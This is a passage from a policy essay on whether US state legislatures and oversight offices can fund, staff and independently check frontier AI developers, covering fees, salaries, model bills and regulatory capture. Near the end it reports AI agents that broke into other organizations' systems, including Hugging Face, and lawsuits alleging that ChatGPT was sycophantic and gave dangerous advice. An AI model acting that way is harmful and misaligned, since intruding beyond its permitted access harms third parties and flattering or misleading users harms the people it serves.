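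In June 2026, two states hired people from outside government for senior AI posts. Illinois hired Kader Sakkaria to guide its AI governance, policy and adoption, as reported in GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026). Maryland recruited a senior adviser for responsible AI from U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that helps governments with technology. GovTech's *Maryland’s New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment* (2026) described his job as supporting responsible use of AI in public services and economic development. These appointments don't show whether states can also attract evaluators, whom other employers are bidding for.

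### Taxes, penalties and fees

California proposed to pay for its two SB 53 posts from the General Fund, which holds most ordinary tax revenue and also pays for schools, health care and prisons. Lawmakers can cut the posts in a tight budget year without most voters noticing. It is also somewhat unusual for California to have taxpayers, rather than frontier developers, pay for this oversight. The state typically charges an industry fees that cover the full cost of licensing and regulating it, as the Legislative Analyst's Office noted in its comments on firearms.

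Money from penalties can be even less reliable. The governor proposed using penalties from consumer-protection cases to pay for four posts under the AI Transparency Act, a separate law. The state had lent $280 million from the fund that holds these penalties to the General Fund over two years, with no mandatory repayment date. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee projected that the penalty fund's balance would drop from $216 million at the end of 2024-25 to $1.9 million in 2026-27. Repayment might come around 2027-28. Until then, the fund has very little in reserve if penalties are low or a case costs more than expected.

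New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. A developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If a developer pays late, DIGIT can hold a hearing and levy an amount equal to what the developer owes, on top of other penalties.

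A fee like this is calculated from the regulator's costs. California similarly sets its charge for emergency calls by dividing the approved spending by the number of phone lines. The charge is currently 41 cents a month for each line, and the law caps it at 80 cents. New York's act has no such formula and does not define "pro rata", so the Department of Financial Services will have to decide whether developers pay equally, by revenue or on some other basis.

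The choice between equal shares and shares based on revenue matters most to the smaller companies. Suppose five developers pay DIGIT's costs of $3 million a year. If they split the costs equally, each pays $600,000, which is 0.12% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. If they pay in proportion to revenue and earn $100 billion between them, that same company pays $15,000. It can afford either amount. Equal shares are simpler to calculate, but shares based on revenue would give smaller developers less reason to fight an increase in DIGIT's budget.

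Charging companies for an oversight body's costs is also safer than charging a fee on each transaction. California's main firearms fee, which buyers pay on each purchase, brought in just over $43 million in 2020-21, when sales were high, but the state expects about $32 million a year from now on. Rising spending has left the account that holds the fee revenue close to insolvency, and the governor proposed moving $8 million of its yearly costs, including 39 positions, to the General Fund for three years. Revenue from a fee on each new AI model would vary in much the same way. A fee on each incident report would be worse, because it would charge companies for admitting to problems.

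Industry funding can make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. The risk is greatest when a payer can refuse to pay or bargain over the amount, and New York's developers can do neither on their own. They can still lobby the legislature, which has to authorize the spending, or challenge how the New York Department of Financial Services calculates their shares. The small number of developers paying increases the risk. The department's whole budget comes from assessments on the firms it regulates, but there are more than 3,000 firms to share the cost. If one of five AI developers merged with another, equal shares for the remaining four would rise from $600,000 to $750,000, and all four would have good reason to question whether DIGIT needed another engineer.

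Even so, New York's arrangement seems clearly better than California's for a small office. It protects the office from most ordinary budget cuts, and companies have less influence over a compulsory fee than over a voluntary grant. State utility regulators have worked with similar fees for decades. Hiring from the industry or relying on it for explanations probably gives companies more influence than the fee does.

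But the fee may not cover everything. The act refers to the costs of administering its obligations and doesn't specifically mention the Attorney General's costs, so ASSET may have to compete for ordinary state money. The act also doesn't mention testing models. If DIGIT paid an outside group to test one, a developer might object that this went beyond administering the act. DIGIT could reduce that risk by stating in a regulation when it needs a test to check a company's report.

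### The pay gap

A state that has the money for a post may still be unable to offer a competitive salary. In 2025, Anthropic often advertised research and engineering jobs with base salaries starting at around $300,000, excluding shares in the company. California's senior IT specialists could earn at most roughly $150,000, and New York's governor is paid $250,000. State pensions and job security narrow the gap a little, but few people who could get either kind of job would choose the state's for the money.

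California's $618,000 is probably not enough for two good evaluators. If each earned $300,000 and benefits and overheads added 40%, the pair would cost $840,000 a year. Testing fifteen new models a year at $50,000 each, the illustrative cost from the previous section, would add $750,000. The total of about $1.6 million is far more than the emergency office's proposed amount, but a fee could easily raise it, since five large developers splitting it equally would each pay less than $320,000. Getting permission to pay a state employee more than the governor earns would be harder.

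A public body does not have to match industry pay to recruit good people. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in 2025 that most offers would fall between £65,000 and £145,000, combining a civil-service salary with an allowance for technical skill. Even the top of that range was well below what leading AI companies paid, yet the institute built a large technical staff. The allowance surely helped, and it is the easiest of the institute's methods for a state to copy, but it may be the least important. The chance to work on unreleased models with other specialists probably helped too, and a state office with two employees would struggle to offer that.

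Fellowships are cheaper. Since 2009, the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises the state, has placed PhD scientists and engineers in the legislature for a year at a time. This shows that technical people will work for a state at modest pay if the commitment is short. But a fellow who leaves after twelve months will have read only one annual round of safety frameworks, and their successor will have to learn from scratch which promises each company has dropped. A fellowship works better for an office that already has a permanent engineer, or as a way to find one.

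States can also borrow staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies lend employees to state governments for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. In principle, New York could ask to borrow an evaluator from CAISI, the federal AI testing center, but the agency would have to agree, and the present federal government opposes much of what the states are doing. Borrowing a researcher from a state university for one or two days a week would be easier because it would not require federal approval.

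Contractors can usually start sooner than employees. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a state agency until January 2027 to plan a public computing cluster. The agency estimated the cost at $2.5 million, and the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the agency expected to use contract workers because of the short deadline. The agency could not break down its estimate. An AI oversight office with no technical staff would face the same problem. It could hire an expert on contract but would find it hard to tell whether the price was fair or the work was good.

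A state that can afford only two posts would probably do best to give one to an experienced evaluator, on a special pay scale and a fixed term of three or four years, and the other to a lawyer or analyst who intends to stay. The evaluator could take a pay cut for a few years without giving up a career in the field, and the permanent colleague would keep the records and remember what each company had promised. No state has yet tested this arrangement on frontier AI, and the office would be without an experienced evaluator whenever that person left, until it hired a replacement. But the office would have someone who could question a developer's test results, which neither California's job descriptions nor New York's first appointments guarantee.

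## Part-time legislatures and where their bills come from

Legislators decide how many people an oversight office can hire and what those people must do. In most states they meet for only a few months a year, and many hold another job. New Mexico's legislators receive no salary. According to Common Cause (2022), in the years up to 2015 they met for an average of about 71 days every two years, and the state spent a little under $200,000 a year per legislator on staff. Legislators in that position have good reason to accept a bill that someone else has written. If a company that the bill would regulate wrote it, the state depends on that company before its oversight office opens.

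Political scientists have studied this kind of dependence for decades, mostly in fields other than AI.

### Comparing a legislature with Congress

Legislative professionalism is the extent to which a legislature's pay, session length and staff support full-time lawmaking. Rocca, Krebs and McArthur (2023) warn in *The Consequences of Legislative Professionalism in U.S. State Legislatures* that the term does not refer to competence or skill. A retired engineer in a part-time legislature may understand AI better than anyone in California's full-time legislature, but she will have less time to use that knowledge and fewer people to help her.

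Political scientist Peverill Squire created the most common measure of legislative professionalism, the Squire index, more than thirty years ago. It averages three ratios that compare a state legislature with Congress on members' pay, days in session, and staff per member. A legislature that matched Congress on all three would score 1.

*A Squire Index Update* (Squire 2023) gives scores for 2021, the latest edition of the index, and an alternative version that leaves out session days. The ratio of a legislature's session days to those of Congress can be calculated from the two versions. In California, the ratios for pay and staff average 0.681, so they add up to 1.362. The full index, which averages all three ratios, is 0.732, so the three add up to 2.196. The difference is 0.834, so California's legislature was in session for about 83% as many days as Congress. The same calculation for Utah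 gives 18%.

| State | Pay and staff (average of the two ratios) | Days in session (ratio) | Squire index, 2021 | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| California | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1 |
| New York | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Illinois | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Colorado | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 19 |
| Utah | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 46 |

The session figures are the least reliable part because they come from 2019 and 2020, and some legislatures kept their sessions open late into the first pandemic year without meeting regularly. The staff figures count everyone on the payroll during the session, including temporary employees, so they don't show whether a legislature employs anyone who could read a model evaluation. Part-time legislatures also vary widely. Colorado's has far fewer resources than California's but scores slightly above the median state for professionalism, while Utah's is among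 the five least professional in the country.

### Who passes ready-made bills

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies together with state legislators, most of them Republicans, to write model bills that the legislators can introduce at home. When Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the group, legislators paid $50 a year to belong and companies paid $7,000 to $25,000. In the early 1990s, ALEC also answered 100 to 200 research requests a month from legislators. Free help of this kind is an information subsidy. Oregon representative Gene Whisnant called ALEC "a great resource". He had little other help outside the session, when his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week.

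In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) compared 49 states using a 1995 survey of state legislators and a leaked scorecard from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which listed 231 of its bills that states had enacted that year. The median state had enacted three ALEC bills. He estimated that a state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy would enact about fourteen, while a state whose legislators spent the largest share would enact about two. Legislative professionalism had a smaller effect, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with nearly two fewer ALEC bills.

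He also concluded that low capacity mattered most in conservative states, where moving from the most to the least professional legislature added eleven ALEC bills, compared with three in the most liberal state. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks because his statistical model works in proportions, so the same proportional effect produces more extra bills wherever the starting number is higher. The term that would have indicated a proportionally stronger effect in conservative states was far from statistically significant.

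His comparison of individual legislators is more convincing. For 1,236 legislators in ten states, he calculated the share of bills each had introduced or sponsored that matched an ALEC model. He assumed that committee leaders had more staff and expertise. Legislators with no leadership role took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more. He compared legislators within the same state, so differences in wealth or population between states can't explain the gap.

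ALEC compiled the scorecard itself, and it covered only one year. But ALEC intended it for internal use, and when Hertel-Fernandez checked the ten states, he could match nearly every entry to a real law. A bigger problem is that ALEC had no rival of similar size on the left, so the results can't show whether overworked legislators favor business or anyone who offers them a finished bill.

A full-time legislature may be open to other kinds of influence. Political scientist Lynda Powell, whose argument Hertel-Fernandez discusses, expects interest groups to have more sway in professional legislatures, because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more. Both arguments could be right, since a company might supply the text of a bill in Utah, where the legislature is part-time, and campaign money in California, where it is full-time.

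### Measuring copied text

States also copy from each other. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, measured how much, using nearly 400 bills on twelve policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They counted how often each word appeared in a law and compared those counts with the counts for every earlier law on the same subject. If A and B are the word counts of two laws, the similarity score is

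Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²),

multiplied by 100. Two laws that use the same words in the same proportions score 100, and two with no words in common score 0. The researchers kept each law's highest score, on the assumption that it pointed to the likeliest source.

Less professional legislatures copied more. The predicted copying score for a law in California, the most professional state, was about 21 points lower than for one in New Hampshire, the least professional. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. Scores were about nine points higher everywhere if an interest group had circulated a model bill on the subject.

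Staff seemed to matter more than time or pay. When the researchers tested all three together, only staff spending had a significant effect. Each extra $100,000 per legislator was associated with a score about four points lower. But the data violated an assumption of their main method, and the effect was no longer significant when they used a method without that assumption. They called the result suggestive, which seems right.

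A high score doesn't always mean careless lawmaking. Oklahoma's "stand your ground" law, on the use of deadly force in self-defense, scored 88 against Florida's, but Oklahoma had extended the protection to people at work, an important change that took few words. In Missouri, though, the governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error lawmakers had copied from an ALEC model.

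Copied laws may also work less well. Jansa later compared how far states' laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation had achieved their aims, and told Route Fifty (2022) that copying was associated with "about a 12% reduction in success". He added that having the policy at all got a state most of the way to those aims. For a part-time legislature, a copied law may well be better than none.

In *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, Hansen and Jansa (2021) extended earlier work on text borrowing to eighteen policies and separated complex laws from simple ones. Legislatures with few resources still copied more on average, but they rewrote complex policies about as much as well-resourced legislatures did. AI regulation is surely complex, so a part-time legislature may put more work into an AI bill than its record on simpler subjects suggests. Word counts can't show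 whether the rewriting improved those laws.

### Does professionalism explain the pattern?

The most professional legislatures are in large states and the least professional are in small ones. Large states may copy less legislation just because they have more universities, lobby groups and lawyers to supply ideas, regardless of what they spend on legislative staff.

Neither of the main studies rules this out. Hertel-Fernandez's state comparison controls for political ideology, unemployment, budget gaps and public attitudes toward big business, but not for population or income. Hansen and colleagues control for income and ideology when estimating whether a state will adopt a policy, but not when estimating how much text it will copy.

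Among individual legislators, the share of ALEC bills was 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative than for the most liberal, about twice the difference between legislators with no leadership role and those with three. The leadership difference remained after Hertel-Fernandez accounted for party and ideology, but committee leaders may differ from their colleagues in other ways. For instance, they have usually served longer and may have less need to put their name to a quick bill.

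The best test would be to follow a state that doubled its legislative staff and see whether it began to copy less. Such cases are rare because legislatures change slowly. The Squire scores for 1979 and 2021 have a correlation of 0.83. A shortage of staff probably leads legislators to rely more on outside drafts, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much yet.

### Term limits

Term limits might make the problem worse, since they force legislators to leave just as they are learning the job. Rocca and colleagues describe California's 1990 limits as a retreat from professionalism after years of reform had built up the legislature. The same ballot measure cut the legislature's budget, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing experienced members from that of losing staff.

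The evidence that term limits increase copying is mixed. In a study of two issues, Garrett and Jansa found that states with term limits borrowed more language. A summary published by LSE (2015) reported that on both issues, legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills rather than other states' experiments. Hansen and colleagues examined twelve policies and estimated an effect in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to count as a finding.

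The executive branch, as well as lobbyists, could gain from inexperienced legislators. In 2002, Carey, Niemi, Powell and Moncrief surveyed legislators in all fifty states and found that term limits strengthened governors and agency officials, while party leaders and committee chairs lost influence. On AI, inexperienced legislators could rely more on the state's own technology department. That would be much less worrying than relying on developers, but it would help only if the department knew something about advanced models.

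### Which states pass AI laws

Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states during the 2023-24 sessions. Professional legislatures under Democratic control, such as California's and New York's, tended to introduce many, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho introduced one each. But Texas ranked seventh in AI bills despite ranking 24th in professionalism, and Virginia ranked fifth despite ranking 33rd. She did not adjust for population or wealth. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions may also introduce more bills on every subject.

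*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. After allowing for other factors, it found that more professional legislatures were no more likely to introduce or pass AI bills. States with high unemployment did less of both. Those with larger economies or full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to pass AI laws, though the evidence for either was weak. Higher inflation also went with less activity, but the researchers used the national rate, which can help explain when states acted but not which ones did.

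This null result deserves some caution because the model had about fifteen explanatory factors but covered very few enacted laws, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also included the size of a state's economy, which overlaps heavily with professionalism. The scale of lawmaking has also changed since. According to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025), states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures.

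Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, covered more recent bills, 385 in all, and looked for combinations of conditions that active states shared. The two that stood out were a Democratic-leaning electorate with a relatively young population, and high income with a Democratic governor. They did not test legislative professionalism. California and New York fit both combinations and also have highly professional legislatures, so their bill counts can't show which of these advantages made the difference.

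### Where AI bills come from

So far, few AI bills seem to be close copies of the best-known model bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025 with three model bills: one from ALEC, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one reportedly from Workday, a large human-resources software company. A bill counted as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a model. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's. That is at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total.

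The matches don't always show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet some of the matching bills date from that year. In those cases, the committee may have borrowed from the bills, or it and the bills' drafters may both have used an older text.

A low count also does not mean that companies had little influence. The comparison covered three model bills and would miss any that a company shared privately. It would also miss a small change to a definition or threshold. In a frontier AI law, for example, changing the revenue figure that makes a developer "large" could exempt a company from most of the law's duties without making the bill look copied.

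Legislators have other places to look for a draft. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* mentions states that drew on the European Union's AI Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes networks of officials from different states who work together on technology policy. Such a network is probably the best source for a part-time legislature, because its members share the drafting without depending on a company. But companies can lobby the network too, and a mistake in its draft could spread to several states.

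### Early laws in Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI act grew out of such a network. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, worked with legislators from other states, including Connecticut's James Maroney, whose similar bill failed that year. The act was the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. Colorado already had some experience regulating algorithms. In 2021 it barred insurers from using algorithms that discriminate by race, sex and other traits, and in 2022 its legislature considered rules for government use of facial recognition.

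*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how Colorado, Idaho and Illinois passed AI regulation between 2019 and 2022. AI was not yet a partisan issue, and legislators often deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics. Sponsors could also place a bill in whichever policy field offered the least resistance. These conditions helped legislatures of very different sizes, but they were already fading as lobbying became better coordinated and the proposals grew tougher. The study covers only bills that passed, so it does not show how often the same approach failed.

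Lawmakers found it easier to pass the Colorado act than to settle what it should require. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked lawmakers to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025, they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

Utah, a young but heavily Republican state, is harder to fit into the general pattern. Its legislature meets for 45 days a year, yet it passed an AI act two months before Colorado did. Utah's act required much less than Colorado's. It mainly required some businesses and professionals to disclose their use of generative AI, and it created an office in the state's commerce department where companies can test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. Leaving the details to an office makes sense for legislators with so little time. It also fits a study by Kroeger, cited by Squire, showing that agency officials do more of the drafting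 where legislatures are less professional.

### From writing a law to judging a model

Part-time legislators can produce AI laws, and they can do so early if they have a good draft to start from. They can compare two bills by reading them, and if they choose wrongly, they can amend the law the following year. Judging an AI system is different because a developer's claims about its model rest on tests and internal records that the legislature has never seen. None of these studies examined whether legislators or their staff could check such technical claims.

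The three states with frontier AI laws suggest that the two abilities can differ widely. All three have legislatures ranked among the ten most professional, yet even California's, ranked first, passed SB 53 with no published estimate of what the emergency office would need for its role.

These legislatures also borrow from each other. New York, ranked third, amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Such copying is useful for frontier AI because if several states ask for the same documents, their officials can compare what a developer sent.

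A part-time legislature that wanted a frontier AI law could reasonably copy an existing one, but it should consider staffing when choosing which. Adopting New York's charge on large developers would give the state a way to pay for an engineer, which California's law would not.

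## How industry help can turn into dependence

A company's free help with a technical question is harder to check than a bill it has drafted, which a legislator can at least read before she votes. Suppose an official in a state oversight office receives a developer's quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of a new model. She can't tell how the company ruled out sabotage, and she has two days to decide whether to ask for more. The company offers a call with one of its researchers, who is well informed and probably honest. She writes a memo based on the call, her superior accepts it, and the office files the summary.

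When a company's researcher explains a technical question to an oversight office, the explanation is ordinary advice if someone in the office could catch a mistake in it. Otherwise, the office is only repeating the company's conclusion under its own name. The arrangement tends to last because each free briefing answers an immediate question, which gives the office less reason to ask for an engineer of its own.

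### Four theories of influence

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006) try to explain why in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They doubt that campaign money is the reason, citing an estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by giving only $180 more, and noting that legislators also make time for think tanks with almost nothing to offer a campaign.

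Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists supply legislators with labor. A legislator cares about more policies than she has the time and staff to pursue. When a lobbyist provides research on one of them, she gets further with the same effort, so she does more on that subject, even though her views stay the same. They compare this help to a matching grant.

The theory predicts that a company will help the members of a part-time AI board who already lean towards its position. A member who prefers voluntary standards may get a well-researched memo, while one who wants strict liability does her own research in her spare time. The board's recommendations can then shift without anyone changing their mind or behaving improperly. An advocacy group could help the second member, if it has the staff. The theory fits salaried agency officials less well, since they have less choice about which subjects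 they work on.

*Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2013) is about regulators' capacity after the financial crisis, when American lawmakers left the structure of the banking industry mostly intact and tried to strengthen its regulators. In McCarty's later model, from *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows far more than anyone else about what each policy would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The model's outcomes favor the firm more as the subject becomes more complex.

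A simpler, made-up example shows why even a well-meaning regulator might accept this. A board must decide how many days of testing to require before a company releases a model. On its own, it would miss the right number by 20 days on average. The company knows the right number and proposes 15 days fewer. The board suspects that the proposal is too low but doesn't know by how much, so it can't add the days back. It still gets closer to the right number by accepting. If the board then hires an engineer who cuts its average error to 10 days, it does better to rely on her than to accept that proposal. The company now has to propose a number within 10 days of the right one to give the board a reason to accept, so hiring the engineer improves the company's advice even if the board keeps taking it.

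In McCarty's model, a firm also puts less into regulating itself when its goals differ from the agency's, because it fears that the agency will use what the agency learns against it. This should worry people who want a tougher regulator, since an AI developer might do less risk research if it expected a state to base stricter rules on that research.

McCarty's model doesn't fit every complex industry. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* gives American drug regulation as an exception, because the regulation itself produces information the regulator needs. Drug makers have to run trials before they can sell a drug. None of the three state AI laws makes a developer wait for approval in this way, so AI oversight is closer to McCarty's model.

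Officials can also have too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how companies and other well-funded groups can overwhelm an agency that is writing a rule, using pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency as her main example. The law requires the agency to consider everything people send but doesn't limit how much they can send. Letters, technical comments and petitions pile up, and groups with less money drop out because they can't keep up with the reading. This can happen even if officials are determined to resist, and even if companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

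Wagner studied rulemaking, so her argument applies most directly to New York's DIGIT, which can write regulations. But long documents can also overwhelm a part-time board outside rulemaking. Anthropic's argument that its misalignment risk was low ran to more than 60 pages. The company had good reasons to write that much, and critics would have complained about a shorter version, but few volunteers could check it. Incident reports have the opposite problem of being too short, since developers can keep them to a few plain sentences.

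The last of the four theories is about trust. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. In one experiment he cites, people offered more money to players whom the researchers had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for a member of the team. The man, who worked for the bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

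Generosity in a trivia game is weak evidence of how an official would treat a risk report. Kwak accepted that in most cases nobody can prove that such influence decided a policy, and said so again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Still, researchers at the leading AI companies are well paid and much admired, and a volunteer who meets them a few times a year could easily give their opinions too much weight.

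These theories point to different remedies. Hiring an engineer would reduce both the problem McCarty describes and the one Hall and Deardorff describe. It would do less about the volume of paperwork that Wagner describes unless the state also made companies summarize what they send. It could even worsen the problem Kwak describes if the engineer had spent her career among the people she now oversees. Kwak's suggestions for that problem include appointing a devil's advocate inside the agency, which even an unpaid board could afford.

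Libertarian and progressive proposals for reducing this dependence partly overlap. An essay from the libertarian Cato Institute recommends simpler rules because regulators rely most on industry when a subject is complex. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* blames small budgets and recommends increasing them, but also recommends cutting unnecessary procedure. Simple rules would suit a small state office, but a rule that only requires a developer to publish a document is simple partly because it leaves the difficult judgments to the developer.

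### Dependence without capture

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it regulates, is a more serious charge than dependence. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone making the charge should define the public interest in a way that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about at least a substantial part of that change. They admit that this standard will miss some cases, but they think false accusations are far more common.

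In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcasting band. Scholars often attributed the decision to pressure from established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. A closer review of the record found no evidence of improper pressure, and listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too.

Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, sets a lower bar. He would presume that regulated companies have captured an agency if it consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies they propose. This is easier to apply to an AI office than a test based on the public interest, because nobody yet agrees on how much testing or disclosure the public interest requires. But an office could also fail Shapiro's test by adopting sensible policies that companies proposed.

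Dependence can develop without bad intent on either side. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on how an agency acting in good faith might "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". An office can be in that position from its first day, before any company has tried to influence it.

### The attorneys general's task force

Companies sometimes help officials by joining the body itself. On November 13, 2025, Attorneys General Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah announced a bipartisan AI task force in partnership with developers including OpenAI and Microsoft. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025) said the task force would identify new problems, develop "basic safeguards" for AI developers to follow, and give the attorneys general a standing forum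 to coordinate their responses. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) described the two men as leading it "in conjunction with several industry leaders" from OpenAI and Microsoft.

So OpenAI and Microsoft would help decide which safeguards they should follow. That may produce practical rules, since the companies know what they can build. But neither the announcement nor the Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force* page explains who would settle a disagreement between a company and an attorney general. The alliance, a nonprofit that helps run the task force, states its aims on that page but lists no safeguards or reports.

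Many attorneys general have meanwhile taken a harder line with OpenAI. In June 2026, a coalition of them subpoenaed the company for documents on subjects including its treatment of minors and its models' sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). On October 14, eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against the company, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and exposes vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). North Carolina and Utah are not among the eight states listed in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan).

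The partnership did not stop attorneys general elsewhere from suing one of the partners. Its effect on the two chairs is less clear, because they may have had other reasons for staying out of the lawsuits. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the lawsuits rely for now on chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. OpenAI did not choose this evidence, and a lawyer can use much of it without knowing how to test a model.

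The attorneys general depended more on companies when they turned to the behavior of AI agents. In September, 26 of them wrote to Congress about agents that had broken into other organizations' systems. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) gives the sequence of events. Hugging Face, which hosts a public library of AI models, reported on July 16 that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own agents. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged incidents of their own. The attorneys general had learned the main facts from a victim and from the companies responsible. They denied that these were isolated accidents and blamed the way companies train their models. But they asked Congress for federal safety testing led by experts, which suggests that they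 did not expect to do the testing themselves.

### The Illinois amendments

Companies also comment on bills, as Anthropic did in Illinois in May 2026. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 went further than the California and New York laws by requiring outside audits. On May 13, the day lawmakers announced the bill, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from being the auditor.

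The following week, lawmakers amended the bill. According to a Capitol News Illinois report carried by CNHI, they drew on recommendations and requests from the state's emergency agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants AI regulation. The amendments specified who could carry out an audit and what it had to include, added protections for proprietary information, pushed the effective deadline back from 2027 to 2028, and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. But other changes would require developers to pay fees, file disclosure statements and cover more subjects in their safety frameworks.

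The report does not attribute the delay and the liability clause to Anthropic, or the new duties to Secure AI. The emergency agency might have wanted an extra year to prepare, and Senate Republicans might have asked for the limit on liability. Anthropic might even have asked for some of the new duties, since it and OpenAI both testified in favor of the bill.

This looks much healthier than a legislator introducing a company's model bill with few changes. Lawmakers heard from four bodies with conflicting interests, including the agency that would have to run the system. They also kept the audits despite continued objections from the trade group TechNet, whose representative said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, eight days after the announcement, so legislators had very little time to test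 anyone's claims about what an auditor could find out.

### Recruitment

People hired from industry bring knowledge that the state can use repeatedly, including against the companies where they learned it. Recruitment may therefore be the best way to get industry expertise, though Kwak's theory is the main reason for caution. New York's first full-time hire at DIGIT came from an AI security company, which probably raises less concern than hiring from one of the developers that DIGIT will oversee.

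Moves from the regulator to industry may matter more than moves the other way. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. If officials regularly leave for the companies they oversee, those who remain may start to think of the companies' staff as colleagues. An AI office would find this hard to prevent while it pays much less than the developers. It can at least make new employees sell any shares in those companies and keep them away from their former employer's reports for a year or two.

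Employees' sense of their role also affects how easily industry can influence them. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they care about the environment. An AI office could better resist industry influence by recruiting some people from consumer protection or safety research, though those recruits might trust advocacy groups too readily.

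### The case for accepting help

Companies know things about their own models that outsiders can't learn without their cooperation. Even the UK AI Security Institute needed Anthropic's help to investigate an attack during the institute's own tests. A state office that refused all such help would know less about the models and wouldn't be more independent in any useful sense.

Moss and Carpenter similarly conclude from McCarty's chapter that relying on industry can bias a regulator's decisions and still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. The Regulatory Review's *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* goes further and argues that legislatures can deliberately use private expertise for public goals.

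Even a captured regulation may be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter start with a regulation's benefits, then subtract its costs and the loss from capture. If the result is still high enough to justify having a regulation, they call the capture weak and recommend repair. If it isn't, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off if the state dropped the regulation or replaced it completely. Transparency laws cost little, so a good deal of capture would still leave some benefit. But the loss from capture could be large if people relax because they believe a state office has checked the companies' claims when nobody has.

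Rivalry between developers also offers some protection. A developer has reason to point out that a competitor's preferred rule would be useless, and advocacy groups have reason to criticize both companies. The Illinois bill benefited from this. But rivals want the same thing on some questions, such as wider liability, from which no large developer has much to gain.

Rival companies also can't check each other's incident reports and summaries of internal risk, because they can't see them. A state can therefore accept company advice on legislation fairly safely if it also listens to others, but it needs its own expert to review these confidential documents.

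### Signs of dependence

Someone checking for dependence can start by asking whether the body has ever rejected a company's technical claim. If it has, they should be able to name the claim, the evidence against it and what the company did next. A public dispute over a late filing wouldn't count.

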